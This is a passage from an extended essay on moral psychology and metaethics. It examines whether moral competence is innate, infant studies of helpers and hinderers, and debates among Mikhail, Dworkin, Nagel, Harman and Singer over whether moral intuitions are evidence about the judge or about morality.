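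The same reasoning applies to means and side effects. May contrasts making a classmate cry to create a diversion with setting off a fire alarm and making the classmate cry as a side effect. A rule against causing tears on purpose forbids only some of the acts that a rule against knowingly causing them forbids. If a child sees people scolded only for harm they did on purpose, the narrower rule is the better guess. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir give a similar explanation of how people learn rules that apply only within their own group, and conclude that we need not assume a deep-rooted tribal bias.

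In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants in the 2016 experiments were given a single example of someone breaking a rule by causing an outcome on purpose, and inferred that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it. One example is weak evidence for this narrow rule. In Ella's nursery it would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so the participants probably leaned towards narrow rules already.

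A nativist could say that people are born with this leaning. Ayars and Nichols suggest that they learn it, because most of the rules they come across forbid acts. Someone who has opened ten bags of marbles, and found that the marbles within each bag were all the same colour, will need to see only one marble from the eleventh bag to guess the colour of the rest. People may likewise have learned what rules are usually like, and apply this to each new rule.

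The account assumes that Ella already has both versions of the rule in mind. To learn about means and side effects, a child also needs the concepts of intention, cause and wrongness. Statistical reasoning can choose between hypotheses but does not explain where they come from. The calculation also assumes that the teacher's corrections are a fair sample of violations. If teachers notice a child putting a toy on a shelf but never notice one leaving it there, Ella would see the same five corrections under either rule and could not use them to work out which was right.

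May adds that many common rules are wide, since people often wrong each other by failing to do things, such as pay debts or wash dishes. A theory of learning has to explain those rules too. A rule against intended harm is also much simpler than Mikhail's principle of double effect, which has four conditions.

The size principle weakens the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Children rarely hear anyone condemn a harmful side effect. If the examples they hear are a fair sample, that rarity is evidence for the narrower rule, which doesn't prohibit such side effects. The argument had treated it as a gap in the children's evidence.

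### A faculty for morality alone

An inborn ability that helps children learn moral rules might also help them learn other things. Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob argue in *Universal Moral Grammar: A Critical Appraisal* (2007) that moral competence is not a *module*, a self-contained system that deals with only one kind of information. Mallon accepts in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out* that the research programme is worthwhile even if the analogy turns out to be weak. But he and Prinz think that studies of brain damage and psychopathy do not support the existence of a dedicated moral organ.

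Psychopaths have IQ scores in the normal range but treat moral rules as mere conventions, which might suggest that their moral faculty alone has failed. Prinz replies that they have trouble with negative emotions in general. They are slow to learn to fear things, startle less than other people and have difficulty recognising sad or angry faces. He argues that without normal emotions they cannot go through the training by which other people acquire moral rules.

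Hauser and colleagues respond that earlier tests on such people were not designed to reveal moral intuitions. Some used Kohlberg's method, which scores justifications, and others asked people to tell moral offences from conventional ones. They describe newer work with six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area that links emotion to decisions. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of acts such as throwing a man off a bridge to save five, but they judged less emotional dilemmas normally. This selective effect is not evidence for a dedicated moral faculty, because the same area is also involved in non-moral decisions.

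They also say that their critics misread them. They hold that only the principles that turn representations of actions, intentions, causes and consequences into a verdict belong to the moral faculty. The systems that produce those representations are not specific to morality, in the same way that much of the machinery for hearing speech may not be specific to language.

This makes the claim more plausible, but evidence from other cultures supports it less, because people in different societies are more likely to share the analysis of causes and intentions than the rules that use it.

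### Principles and parameters

Chomsky faced a similar problem, since children are supposed to have the same inborn grammar but grow up speaking different languages. He proposed that universal grammar contains fixed principles and switches, or *parameters*, which a child sets by listening. One switch determines whether words like "in" come before or after the noun. English speakers say "in Tokyo", while Japanese speakers say "Tokyo ni". Prinz compares this to a fish called the blue-headed wrasse. When the male that leads a group dies, the largest female turns into a male. The fish's sex has two possible settings, and its surroundings determine which one it has.

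Hauser (2008) applies the idea to morality in his Tanner Lectures. He proposes that cultures select from options that biology makes available, and that this explains both why some societies permit killings that others punish and why some speak Korean and others French. Hauser, Young and Cushman suggest that judgments about incest may have a default setting. Evolution may have disposed people to reject sex between first cousins or closer relatives, while leaving the local culture some room to change this.

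If moral differences came from switches, we would expect a limited number of variations on the same basic rules. Prinz argues that rules about harm vary too much for that. Among the Ilongot of Luzon, in the Philippines, a boy became a man by beheading an innocent person from another village. Other societies have permitted harm for punishment, beauty, conquest or fun. A nativist could describe all this as a universal ban on harm with different exceptions, but if anything can be an exception, the ban doesn't rule out any particular harm.

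Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) ask whether people with different moral grammars would find each other incomprehensible, as speakers of Chinese and Italian do. It seems they would not, because a reader can understand the Ilongot rule from a single sentence, even while finding it appalling, but could not learn Italian from one.

Dupoux and Jacob also rejected the idea of moral parameters. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, find little evidence for them either, though they think the ease with which people learn moral rules suggests that the brain is somehow prepared to learn them.

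On Dwyer's more cautious version of the hypothesis, the inborn endowment only sets limits, and the local environment shapes the child's moral grammar within them. This does not require a fixed set of switches, so head-hunting does not refute it. But it implies that there are moral systems no child could acquire, and a nativist needs to say what they are. No society forbids theft only on odd-numbered days, but that example would not be enough, because such a rule would be useless and hard to remember, so its absence can be explained without an inborn limit.

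### Helpers and hinderers

Infants have had less time to learn from other people, so many psychologists have looked to them for evidence of inborn morality. In a well-known experiment from 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could then reach for one of the two characters, 88% of the ten-month-olds and all of the six-month-olds chose the helper, according to Interaksyon's *Are we moral blank slates at birth?*

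*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) questioned whether the infants were judging the characters' behaviour. It argued that they might simply be drawn to whichever character they had seen alongside an eye-catching event, such as the climber bouncing at the top of the hill. Its experimenters could easily shift infants' preferences.

A much larger replication failed to find the original effect. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and included 567 of them in the analysis. Of those who saw the helping and hindering scenes, 49.34% preferred the helper, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers, who included Hamlin, concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier work had suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

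The dispute has continued. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, point out that infants still prefer helpers when researchers pool all the studies, including the failures. In their own online experiments, 11-month-olds looked longer at a puppet that always returned a lost ball than at one that always took it away. But when one of the two puppets acted out of character in one of the five scenes, the preference became doubtful or disappeared.

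Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested much younger babies, only five days old. Eighteen newborns watched two videos side by side, one of a ball helping another up a slope and one of a ball pushing another down. They looked at the helping for an average of 45.6 seconds and at the pushing for 30.1 seconds. Newborns who saw the same pushing done to an object that never moved by itself showed no reliable preference overall. Another 18 babies repeated the main result, though the researchers could not repeat the comparison with the inert object. The groups were small, and Geraci and colleagues leave open whether such responses are moral.

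*A sociomoral quarrel* (Ruffman and Kong, 2026) reviews the main kinds of evidence for an "innate moral core", including experiments on helping, fairness and empathy, and finds none of it clear. It dates the first good evidence of moral behaviour to about 18 to 24 months, when children begin to recognise themselves and to understand that other people have feelings separate from their own. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (Surian, Parise and Geraci, 2025), however, proposes that infants may have a core concept of justice with four parts, and finds some evidence for three of them.

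Experience seems to matter even in the first year or so. According to Pereira (2026), researchers at the University of Toronto found that 12-month-olds could judge characters as good, bad or in between, and that those who had siblings and also went to daycare did better. This fits a learning account well, but a nativist can accept it too, because a child with an inborn capacity for language still has to hear people talk in order to learn one.

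None of these experiments tests a rule of Mikhail's grammar. An infant may like helpers, or take helping as a sign that two characters are close, without thinking that hindering is forbidden. Finding that infants have no moral preferences would not refute nativism either, since an inborn trait can appear long after birth, as puberty does.

### The argument in linguistics today

Linguists still disagree about the argument that moral nativists borrowed. Dupre considers it the most powerful argument for an inborn language faculty, but describes critics who attack each of its premises. Some say that children do hear the sentences they need to learn grammar. Others say that general learning methods are more powerful than Chomsky assumed, and the debate now includes language models that learn grammar from text.

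The two sides are also closer than they once were. Hardly anyone now believes that the mind starts as a blank slate. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, a prominent critic of linguistic nativism, thinks that children are born with abilities to find patterns, read other people's minds and cooperate, but he denies that they have an inborn system used only for language. Nativists now talk less about inborn knowledge of grammar and more about limits or biases that guide its development. The preparation for moral learning that Rex and Abrantes suspect could consist of abilities like those Tomasello describes or of limits or biases like those nativists describe.

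Dupre also thinks "Is language innate?" is a badly posed question, because different parts of language may have different origins. The same is probably true of morality. In the 2006 study, people who judged it worse to cause harm than to allow it could usually state that principle, so parents could teach it to their children in words. Parents are much less likely to be able to explain the difference between means and side effects, so children must either work it out from examples, as Nichols proposes, or have some inborn help.

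## Evidence about the judge or evidence about morality

Suppose psychologists established that Maria's mind contains a principle against using people as means, and found out whether she was born with it or worked it out as a young child. Their findings would explain why she condemns Frank, but they wouldn't show whether he did wrong.

The word "judgment" can mean either the act of judging or the claim a person accepts, so it is easy to draw a conclusion about one from evidence for the other. When Maria judges that pushing the man is wrong, it is a fact about her that she judges this, even if pushing him is admirable. The claim she accepts is about pushing, and it could be true even if nobody had ever thought so.

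### Intuitings and intuiteds

Prevett (1990), in *In Defense of a Linguistic Model for Reflective Equilibrium in Ethics*, distinguishes "intuitings", the occurrences of intuitions, from "intuiteds", their contents. The two need different explanations. When a doctor judges that a patient has died, a heart attack may explain the death, but the doctor makes the judgment because of feeling no pulse and having certain beliefs about the signs of death.

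Prevett uses the distinction against an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. According to Fodor, something is evidence for a theory only if the theory explains it. Speakers' intuitions are the evidence for a grammar, and explaining them takes psychology, so he concludes that grammar is part of psychology. The same reasoning would make any moral theory that rests on intuitions part of psychology too.

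Prevett replies that explaining intuitions requires psychology only if it means explaining the act of having them. A full account of why an astronomer made an observation would mention the astronomer's eyes and beliefs, but astronomy explains what the astronomer saw. Using intuitions as data therefore leaves open what a theory is about, and whether there is anything beyond the intuition to explain. An experience can have content even when nothing corresponds to it, as when someone sees a face in a cloud.

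Maria's judgment could relate to the wrongness of the push in three ways. It could be a *reading* of an independent fact, as a thermometer shows 30 degrees because the air is at 30 degrees. It could be *part of what makes the push wrong*, as a jury's verdict is part of what makes a defendant legally guilty. Or it could have *no bearing* on whether the push is wrong.

### Dworkin's two models

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives two accounts of why a moral theory should fit people's intuitions. Under one, the *natural model*, justice exists independently of what anyone thinks, and people have a moral faculty that detects it in particular cases. The intuition that slavery is wrong is a clue to a deeper principle, as a physical observation is to a law of physics. Dworkin compares the philosopher to a naturalist who works out an animal's shape from fragments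 of its bones.

Under the *constructive model*, the philosopher is more like a sculptor who finds a pile of bones and carves the animal that fits them best, without assuming that it ever lived. Dworkin's example is a judge who must decide whether people have a legal right to privacy, which no court has yet recognised. The judge looks for principles that would justify the earlier decisions and settle the new case. The judge need not think that those decisions were partial observations of a moral reality. The judge should respect them because officials with power over others should act on a public and consistent theory. Otherwise officials could appeal to private intuitions that might hide prejudice or self-interest.

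The models differ on what an official should do when her intuitions conflict. Suppose she thinks that attempted murder deserves a lighter punishment than murder, but also that guilt depends only on what a person intended. Under the natural model, she may keep both intuitions, as an astronomer keeps two sound observations that no theory can yet reconcile. Under the constructive model, she has to give one up, even if she hopes to someday find a principle that reconciles them.

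The constructive model leaves open whether convictions are true, so an intuition about slavery may restrict what an official can consistently do even if it has no bearing on whether slavery really is unjust.

Dworkin argues that only the constructive model fits Rawls's method, in which people may drop an intuition to make their principles and judgments agree. If intuitions were observations, this would be "cooking the evidence", like a naturalist rubbing out footprints that don't match the animal. Scientists do dismiss some observations, such as water in a desert, but they have to explain the mirage with laws of optics. Dworkin adds that people cannot explain away their own convictions like this. A colour-blind man can accept that his eyes mislead him, but someone whose conviction about slavery still seems as sound as all her others has no reason to think that it is an illusion.

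That last step is too strong. Someone who has measured two equal lines can accept that they are equal even if they still look unequal. The natural model can therefore allow people to discard a persistent intuition if they can explain the error. But people can check lines with a ruler, whereas they can check an intuition about slavery only against other moral convictions and theories of what distorts those convictions.

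Dworkin later took a firmer position on truth. In his late work, he defended moral truth and criticised political constructivism, according to *Ronald Dworkin's Criticism of John Rawls' Political Constructivism* (2025).

Mikhail (2011), in *Ronald Dworkin and the Distinction between I-Morality and E-Morality*, calls Dworkin one of the few early readers to show any enthusiasm for Rawls's comparison with grammar, but as the chapter's title suggests, the two disagree about the comparison's subject. Dworkin's naturalist and sculptor both want a theory of justice, whereas Mikhail wants a theory of the system in an individual's mind. Such a theory has to fit Maria's considered judgments because the system it describes produces them, which is a simpler reason than either of Dworkin's.

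### What a grammar is about

The comparison with linguistics cannot by itself show whether moral intuitions are evidence about the judge or about morality, because philosophers of linguistics have the same dispute about grammar.

Dwyer emphasises Chomsky's warning that there is no serious science of languages like French or Mandarin, only of what individual speakers have in their heads. A sentence is grammatical for a speaker if her I-language, the grammar in her head, allows it, and there is no further fact about whether it is *really* grammatical. By analogy, a moral grammar describes what an individual's moral system permits. Dwyer accepts the consequence that being a moral creature has very little to do with behaving well. It depends on the ability to judge acts in moral terms, which a slave trader may have in full.

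The philosopher Jerrold Katz argued in 1981 that sentences are abstract objects, like numbers. Psychologists can study how people learn to add, but arithmetic is about numbers, not people. Katz thought that linguistics is likewise about sentences, not speakers. The moral counterpart of his view is that principles of right and wrong hold whether or not any mind contains them, and that intuition is a way of grasping them. This view comes close to Dworkin's natural model but has an extra problem. Air warms a thermometer, but abstract objects have no effects on anything, so a defender has to explain how a mind could come to agree with them.

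In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), Michael Devitt argues that linguistics is about the sentences people actually speak and write. The rules governing those sentences need not be the rules in speakers' heads. On his account, a speaker's intuition is a quick opinion based on experience, not a direct product of competence. It is like the opinion of a fossil hunter who glimpses something white in a rock and thinks "jawbone". Ordinary speakers are usually right about simple sentences, and linguists should be better at judging hard ones.

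If moral intuitions are opinions of this kind, they can be wrong, and experts should be wrong less often. But the order in which people see two trolley cases affects the judgments of ethics professors at least as much as those of other people, so it is hard to say who the experts are. It is also unclear what the moral counterpart of speech would be. The obvious candidate is the customs people follow, but an accurate theory of those customs would include slavery wherever people practise it.

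### Nagel's disanalogy

Thomas Nagel rejected the analogy in a 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice*. The argument has five steps:

1. The intuitions of native speakers are decisive about grammar. Whatever they agree on is English.
2. The intuitions of ordinary people are not decisive about morality. Whatever they agree in condemning is not necessarily wrong.
3. A plausible ethical theory can therefore give people reason to change their moral intuitions, while a plausible grammar cannot do the same for their intuitions about sentences.
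4. The final test of a linguistic theory is whether it explains the data, and this is not the final test of an ethical theory.
5. So the analogy between the two is false.

The second step applies to shared approval as well as shared condemnation, and slavery is a good test of it. Nagel elsewhere describes slavery as Rawls's paradigm of injustice. For Rawls, any moral theory must explain what is wrong with slavery, and it is not enough to say that slavery harms the enslaved more than it benefits their owners.

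Imagine a valley where everyone, including the enslaved, thinks slavery is permissible. They have considered the question calmly and are certain. They also say "I didn't see nobody" to mean that they saw nobody. A linguist who visits will conclude that the double negative is grammatical in the valley's dialect. A schoolteacher from elsewhere who calls it a mistake is applying the rules of another dialect. An anthropologist may likewise conclude that their moral systems permit slavery, but it does not follow that slavery in the valley is permissible.

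### Mikhail's reply from competence

Mikhail replies that Nagel neglects the distinction between competence and performance. The first step of Nagel's argument is wrong about linguistics. Linguists count the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog as grammatical, although most English speakers reject it. Speakers' intuitions are evidence about grammar, and a linguist with a good enough explanation can overrule them.

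Mikhail can also use this reply to say that the agreement about slavery in the valley may not come from people's moral competence. Owners have a great deal to gain from thinking that slavery is permissible, and the enslaved have a great deal to fear from thinking otherwise. Prevett similarly argues that moral judgments involve people's self-interest, self-esteem and security far more than judgments about sentences do, so theories of distortion should play a larger part in ethics than in linguistics. These theories may also help settle disagreements, because people are more willing to give up a belief when they can see how they came to hold it wrongly.

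This reply corrects Nagel's account of linguistics, but the argument still works if its first step is changed to the claim that whatever a speaker's *competence* allows is grammatical for that speaker. On Chomsky's view, this is nearly true by definition. The corresponding claim about morality, that whatever a person's moral competence allows is permissible, is not. People in the valley might still approve of slavery even without any fear or greed, because children there may have acquired a rule that permits it, as they acquired the double negative.

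A "performance error" is also an error only by the standard of the person's own moral competence. The philosophers Nichols and Knobe used the term for certain intuitions about moral responsibility, but Kimbrough points out that they did not claim to have shown that those intuitions were false. Suppose a slave trader in the valley gets drunk one night and says, weeping, that the auctions are monstrous. In the morning he has no idea why he said it. If his moral system permits slavery, the outburst was a performance error, even though what he said was true.

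### Enoch and Mikhail

The philosopher David Enoch took up Nagel's side of the argument in 2013, in a symposium on Mikhail's book. According to the abstract of a 2024 University of Oslo seminar paper, Mikhail charges Nagel with neglecting the competence–performance distinction, and Enoch suggests that Mikhail fails to grasp the force of some of Nagel's criticisms. Both could be right, as the drunken trader example shows. Mikhail can use the distinction to explain why the valley's agreement need not reflect its people's competence, but the distinction does not bear on Nagel's second step, which is about whether their verdict is correct.

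Mikhail replied in the same symposium. *Symposium on "Elements of Moral Cognition" in Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies* lists the topics of the reply, which include the relations among descriptive ethics, normative ethics and metaethics. Descriptive ethics studies how people judge, normative ethics studies what they ought to do, and metaethics studies what could make a moral claim true. A moral grammarian's best defence is to keep these questions apart. If a grammar only describes how people judge, the possibility that they judge wrongly is no objection to it.

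Kürthy defends a position of this sort, the "independence thesis", which holds that researchers can study moral cognition without taking sides in normative ethics or metaethics. In Kürthy's example, Roy is walking alone in a forest when he sees a small girl drowning in a pond. It seems true, and more than a matter of opinion, that Roy must help her. Metaethicists ask what could make this true, while Kürthy asks what about our minds leads us to judge that he must.

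The defence works, but it concedes much of what Nagel wanted. If the grammar describes only the people who judge, its success gives us no reason to think that the principle of double effect is correct, or that it is really wrong for Ned to throw the switch. Mikhail also lists "the naturalistic foundation of human rights" among his topics, and that requires more than a description of judges. Even if every human were born with a rule against battery, we would need a further premise to show that anyone has a right not to suffer it.

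The Oslo paper concludes that Mikhail and Enoch are both right and that the debate has blurred several distinctions, including those between normative and descriptive questions and between two things that "moral judgment" can refer to. It also mentions Chomsky's early and mature notions of competence. In 1965 Chomsky wrote of a speaker's knowledge of "his language", which sounds like something outside the speaker that he could know well or badly. An I-language, Chomsky's later notion, is the speaker's own system, and there is no external standard by which it could be wrong. Just as "his language" suggests an external language, hearing that Maria has "moral knowledge" may lead people to suppose that there is a morality she knows correctly. In Mikhail's technical sense, she would have moral knowledge even if every rule in her head were mistaken.

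### Why anyone should trust an intuition

Prevett thinks that intuitions can still be evidence about more than the person who has them, provided there is some independent reason to think they are reliable. There is such a reason for language, because a person could hardly speak her language if she were very mistaken about which sentences belong to it. So if she rejects a sentence, that is some evidence that it is ungrammatical, whether the theory is about her mind or about the language she shares with others.

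A person with badly mistaken moral views can live among others for decades, so the moral version needs a different reason. Prevett suggests one that applies to widespread and long-lasting norms, which express equal consideration for everyone affected. Great inequalities tend to make a society unstable when those who suffer from them can act on their own behalf. People therefore have had reason to become fairly good, over time, at recognising criteria for behaviour that help keep a society stable.

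Because of the proviso, Prevett's argument does not support the approval of slavery in the valley, however old and widespread it may be, since slavery works by preventing the enslaved from acting on their own behalf. But the argument also lends little support to other norms that developed where women, serfs or the poor could not act for themselves, as was the case for much of history. At most, it shows that people can recognise what keeps a society stable. To reach a conclusion about what is right, it needs the further claim that giving everyone equal consideration is right. Prevett herself accepts a version of the is/ought distinction on which no consistent set of non-moral statements entails a moral one, so the argument needs a moral premise.

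### Harman's argument from explanation

Harman, an early defender of the analogy with language, also gave the best-known argument that moral judgments are not evidence of moral facts (*The Nature of Morality*, 1977).

Suppose you turn a corner and see some boys pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You don't need to reason your way to the conclusion that this is wrong, and might say that you can see it is. A physicist who sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, may think just as immediately, "There goes a proton." Harman's argument is that only the physicist has observed something that supports the claim:

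1. An observation supports a claim only if the truth of the claim helps to explain why the person made the observation.
2. The best explanation of why the physicist thought "There goes a proton" includes a proton, which left the trail.
3. The best explanation of why you thought "That's wrong" includes what the boys did and your moral psychology. It does not matter to this explanation whether burning the cat really was wrong.
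4. So your judgment does not support the claim that it was wrong.

In Prevett's terms, Harman requires the intuited to help explain the intuiting. The wrongness of burning the cat must be part of why you came to think it wrong, as the star is part of why the astronomer sees it. This is a stricter demand than the one Prevett answers on behalf of the astronomer, and a moral theory does not meet it just by explaining why burning the cat is wrong.

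Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) by asking what you would have thought if the act had not been wrong. For it not to be wrong, something else about it would have to be different. For example, the boys might have been pouring water on the cat to cool it on a hot day, and then you would not have thought they were doing wrong. So your judgment does depend on whether the act is wrong, much as the physicist's depends on whether there is a proton.

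Sturgeon also pointed out that people cite moral facts as causes all the time. For example, slavery is ancient, but strong and widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and North America. One explanation, which Sturgeon takes from historians, is that the slavery practised in British and French America was much worse than earlier forms. If that is right, the badness of slavery helped to cause the belief that it was bad.

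A follower of Harman can answer that the whippings and the sale of children were the whole cause. Asking what would have happened otherwise does not always identify a cause. When a train hits someone at a crossing on a sunny day, its shadow reaches the crossing too. If there had been no shadow, there would have been no train and nobody would have been hit, but the shadow did not cause the injury. Wrongness might likewise accompany cruelty without being a cause.

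Whether wrongness has any effect depends on what it is. If it consists in facts such as cruelty, as heat consists in the motion of molecules, then it has the same effects as those facts, and Sturgeon's reply succeeds. If it is something further, it may have no more effect than the shadow. Sturgeon acknowledges that he relies on moral assumptions in deciding what would have to change for the act not to be wrong. But physicists also rely on a theory of particles when they decide what the chamber would have looked like without the proton. The two sides disagree about whether moral theory has earned that sort of trust, and the example of the burning cat cannot settle the disagreement.

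### Whether a successful grammar helps Harman

In 1977, the claim that psychology could fully explain moral judgments was mostly a promise. A successful moral grammar would partly fulfill it. Mikhail's rules derive the verdict "impermissible" from Frank's story without assuming that the push really is wrong, and the derivation works whether or not the rule against battery is correct.

This helps Harman less than it seems to. A complete theory of vision would explain how people recognise tables, but nobody would conclude from it that tables don't exist, because the explanation would begin with light bouncing off a table. A moral grammar also begins with facts outside the judge, such as that a man was thrown off a bridge without his consent to stop a trolley. Harman can accept every line of the derivation, and so can someone who thinks that wrongness consists in facts of this kind. They will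 disagree about whether the grammar shows how people detect wrongness, as Harman's opponent thinks, or what people react to, as Harman thinks.

The experiments on moral grammar do favour Harman in one respect, because their cases are hypothetical. Visitors to the Moral Sense Test only read a few sentences about Frank, so the wrongness of an actual push cannot have caused their verdicts, whereas the cruelty of actual slavery may have caused people to oppose it. Prevett notes that judgments about hypothetical situations are not observations at all. We need to explain why the visitors have a rule that produces this verdict when they read such a story.

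For that reason, where the rules come from matters more to Harman's argument than what they are. Suppose Ella learns to distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect from which children her teacher corrects, and her teacher learned it the same way. Suppose also that the habit of drawing this distinction spread because groups that had it quarrelled less. This would explain why people have the rule without assuming that the rule is correct. If the explanation were true, people would have had the same intuitions about Ned and Oscar whatever the moral facts were, unless a rule's being correct has something to do with its preventing quarrels.

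Some realists, who believe in moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, accept that they have to supply such a connection. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) considers the strongest form of the challenge to be explaining why people's normative beliefs correlate with normative truths that do not depend on those beliefs. Enoch's answer is an evolutionary "pre-established harmony". Roughly, evolution has inclined people to value survival and what promotes it, and survival is at least somewhat good, so people's normative beliefs tend towards the truth even though the truth had no part in causing them.

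The answer assumes that survival is good, which is itself a moral claim, so it will not persuade someone who doubts all moral claims. For someone who accepts a few, it may explain how people could be right to object to battery. It is less helpful with fine distinctions, because our ancestors' survival can hardly have depended on details such as whether a victim's body or a heavy object behind it stops a trolley.

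Psychology can also cast doubt on a particular verdict without casting doubt on morality as a whole. Greene and colleagues found that people object more to killing a man by pushing him than to dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. If the only difference is that one killer uses his muscles, and that makes no moral difference, then people should not judge the two acts differently. The experiment supports the first premise, but the second is a moral claim that the data cannot establish. The data also cannot show whether people should think worse of the switch or better of the push.

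### If a moral system settles what is wrong

Harman held that acts can be right or wrong, but only relative to a moral framework, just as objects can move or stay still only relative to a frame of reference. If the moral framework is a person's I-morality, then the person's own moral system determines what is wrong for them.

This kind of relativism makes moral intuitions very good evidence of what is wrong. Maria's considered judgments reveal her moral system, and that system makes certain acts wrong for her. She can still make mistakes. When she lost track of a fact in the long version of Ned's story and said it was permissible for him to throw the switch, she was wrong by her own principles. The analogy with grammar then holds even where Nagel thought it failed, because a speaker's I-language also determines what is grammatical for her, and she can still misjudge a sentence.

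The drawback is that slavery is not wrong for the people of the valley if their moral systems permit it. Visitors may condemn it by their own standards and fight to end it, but they cannot say that the people there are mistaken. Harman was willing to accept such conclusions. In a 1975 defence of relativism, he argued that it is odd to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the murder of the Jews, because "ought" in that sense implies that Hitler had a reason not to. Harman thought that we can still call Hitler evil.

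Most people will regard the valley as a counterexample to relativism. A relativist can reply that their reaction is just another intuition, and is evidence only about their own moral systems. But those systems include judgments that are awkward for relativism. Even three-year-olds think that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and many adults judge slavery to be wrong everywhere, including in places where everyone accepts it. By contrast, English speakers do not think that Japanese speakers who say "Tokyo ni" have put the word for "in" on the wrong side. A descriptively adequate moral grammar for adults who judge slavery this way would therefore have to include their judgment that the valley's moral system, or their own, could be mistaken.

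## Whether moral theory becomes descriptive psychology

A psychologist can record Maria's belief that her own moral system might be mistaken, and explain how she came to hold it, without asking whether the system is in fact mistaken. Moral philosophers have usually wanted to ask. But if moral theory is as much like linguistics as Rawls suggested, their subject may already belong to the psychologists. The argument is short:

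1. The data of moral theory are people's considered judgments.
2. Moral theory aims to find principles that yield those judgments.
3. A theory that aims to yield people's judgments describes those people.
4. So moral theory is a branch of psychology.

The conclusion would affect more than Rawls's followers. A person reaches *reflective equilibrium* when their principles and considered judgments agree after they have revised each in light of the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the idea formally expresses the standard practice of moral and political philosophers.

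Prevett would deny that a theory describes the people who make moral judgments just because it yields those judgments, since an astronomical theory yields the observations astronomers make without describing astronomers. Rawls could not easily give this answer in 1971, because he wrote that "one may regard a theory of justice as describing our sense of justice" and called his own a theory of the moral sentiments, after the title of Adam Smith's book.

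### Hare and Singer

In a 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher R. M. Hare accepted the argument as an account of what Rawls was doing, and concluded that Rawls was not doing moral philosophy. Hare thought linguists were right to test a theory against what people say when they speak carefully, because speakers settle what is correct in their language. But he held that the only moral theories this method can test are anthropological ones, about what people think they ought to do. Nagel made much the same objection that year, and the valley where everyone approves of slavery also illustrates Hare's version.

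Peter Singer, a utilitarian, rejected both the aim and the data in 1974. He thought moral philosophers should produce theories that guide conduct. A description of Maria's moral system cannot guide her, because after reading it she still has to decide whether to go on judging that way. He also argued that the judgments used as data might come from religions people no longer believe in, from warped views of sex, or from customs that helped a group survive in conditions that disappeared long ago. If so, philosophers would do better to set the judgments aside and start from axioms as close to self-evident as they can find. Singer added that a theory tested against people's judgments is valid only for the people whose judgments it fits, so two societies could have conflicting theories that were both valid.

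*Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (Singer, 2005) later drew on psychology for the same purpose. A *heuristic* is a mental shortcut that gives a quick and usually adequate answer. Singer argues that once we understand how heuristics affect moral judgment, a clash with common intuitions is no longer a good objection to utilitarianism, and that nobody should test moral theories by reflective equilibrium. For instance, an aversion to shoving would serve people well in ordinary life, where shoving someone seldom saves anybody, but it could mislead them about Frank.

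In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil defends Rawls against both critics, arguing that Rawls relies on judgments on which competent judges agree, and that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. This defense fits Rawls's 1951 view better than his 1971 view, which no longer required judges to agree. Agreement also cannot exclude the valley's verdict, since everyone there agrees. The earlier requirement that a competent judge weigh everyone's interests equally would exclude it.

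Singer's alternative is easier to object to. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian whom Singer prefers to Rawls as a model, thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's. Someone who accepts this because it seems obvious on reflection is also relying on a considered judgment, though a very general one. Singer can answer that general judgments are less likely to be shaped by old customs. That may be true, but it is a claim about where judgments come from, so it needs evidence.

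### Five separate problems

Mikhail's main reply is that the critics run together questions that Rawls kept apart. He finds five in Rawls's work:

- Which principles describe people's moral competence?
- How do people acquire those principles?
- How do people put them to use in their actual conduct?
- Which moral principles are justified?
- How can anyone justify a moral principle at all?

The comparison with grammar covers only the description of moral competence and its acquisition. Mikhail can therefore accept the whole argument for this descriptive part of moral theory and still deny that moral theory is only descriptive. Hare's objection does not apply to the descriptive part.

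Mikhail also objects that Hare and Singer assume answers to the questions that the research programme is meant to investigate. Singer's suggestion that people's judgments come from discarded religions is a theory of how they acquired those judgments, and he did not test it. The later Moral Sense Test provides some evidence against it, since every religious group large enough to test accepted Denise's act more often than Frank's.

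But Singer does not need a complete theory of moral learning to ask why anyone should trust these judgments. Saying that they might not come from dead religions does not answer his question, which would be just as pressing if Mikhail's programme traced them to evolution instead.

Although Rawls kept the problems apart, he thought that a good description could contribute to a justification, and he gave different accounts of how.

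### Principles from good judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls held that principles that account for the considered judgments of competent judges have a presumption in their favour. Mikhail takes him to mean that the theorist should describe first, then treat a successful description as a provisional answer to the normative question.

The presumption comes from the quality of the judgments. Suppose a hospital's best doctors, working without hurry and with full notes, agree on the diagnosis in hundreds of cases, and someone finds a short set of rules that reproduces their diagnoses. The rules describe the doctors, but they are probably also good rules for diagnosing patients, because the doctors were probably right. Rawls also thought that competent judges should come to accept the principles after discussing them freely, and that the principles should help with cases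 on which the judges hesitate or disagree.

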